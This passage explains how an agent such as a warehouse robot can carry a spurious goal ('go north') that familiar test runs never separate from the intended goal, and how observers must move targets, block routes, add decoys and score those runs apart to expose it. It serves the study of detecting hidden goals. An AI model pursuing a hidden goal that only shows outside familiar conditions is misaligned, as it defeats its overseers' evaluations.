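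Even when the labels are clean, runs under familiar conditions may not reveal a spurious goal. If the warehouse robot's loading bay is always at the north end, new journeys add bits to the advantage of both "reach the bay" and "go north" without showing which goal the robot has. The observer has to move the bay, block the usual route or add a decoy such as the useless key. The observer also has to score those runs separately, because a large number of familiar runs can outweigh a few informative ones in the average.
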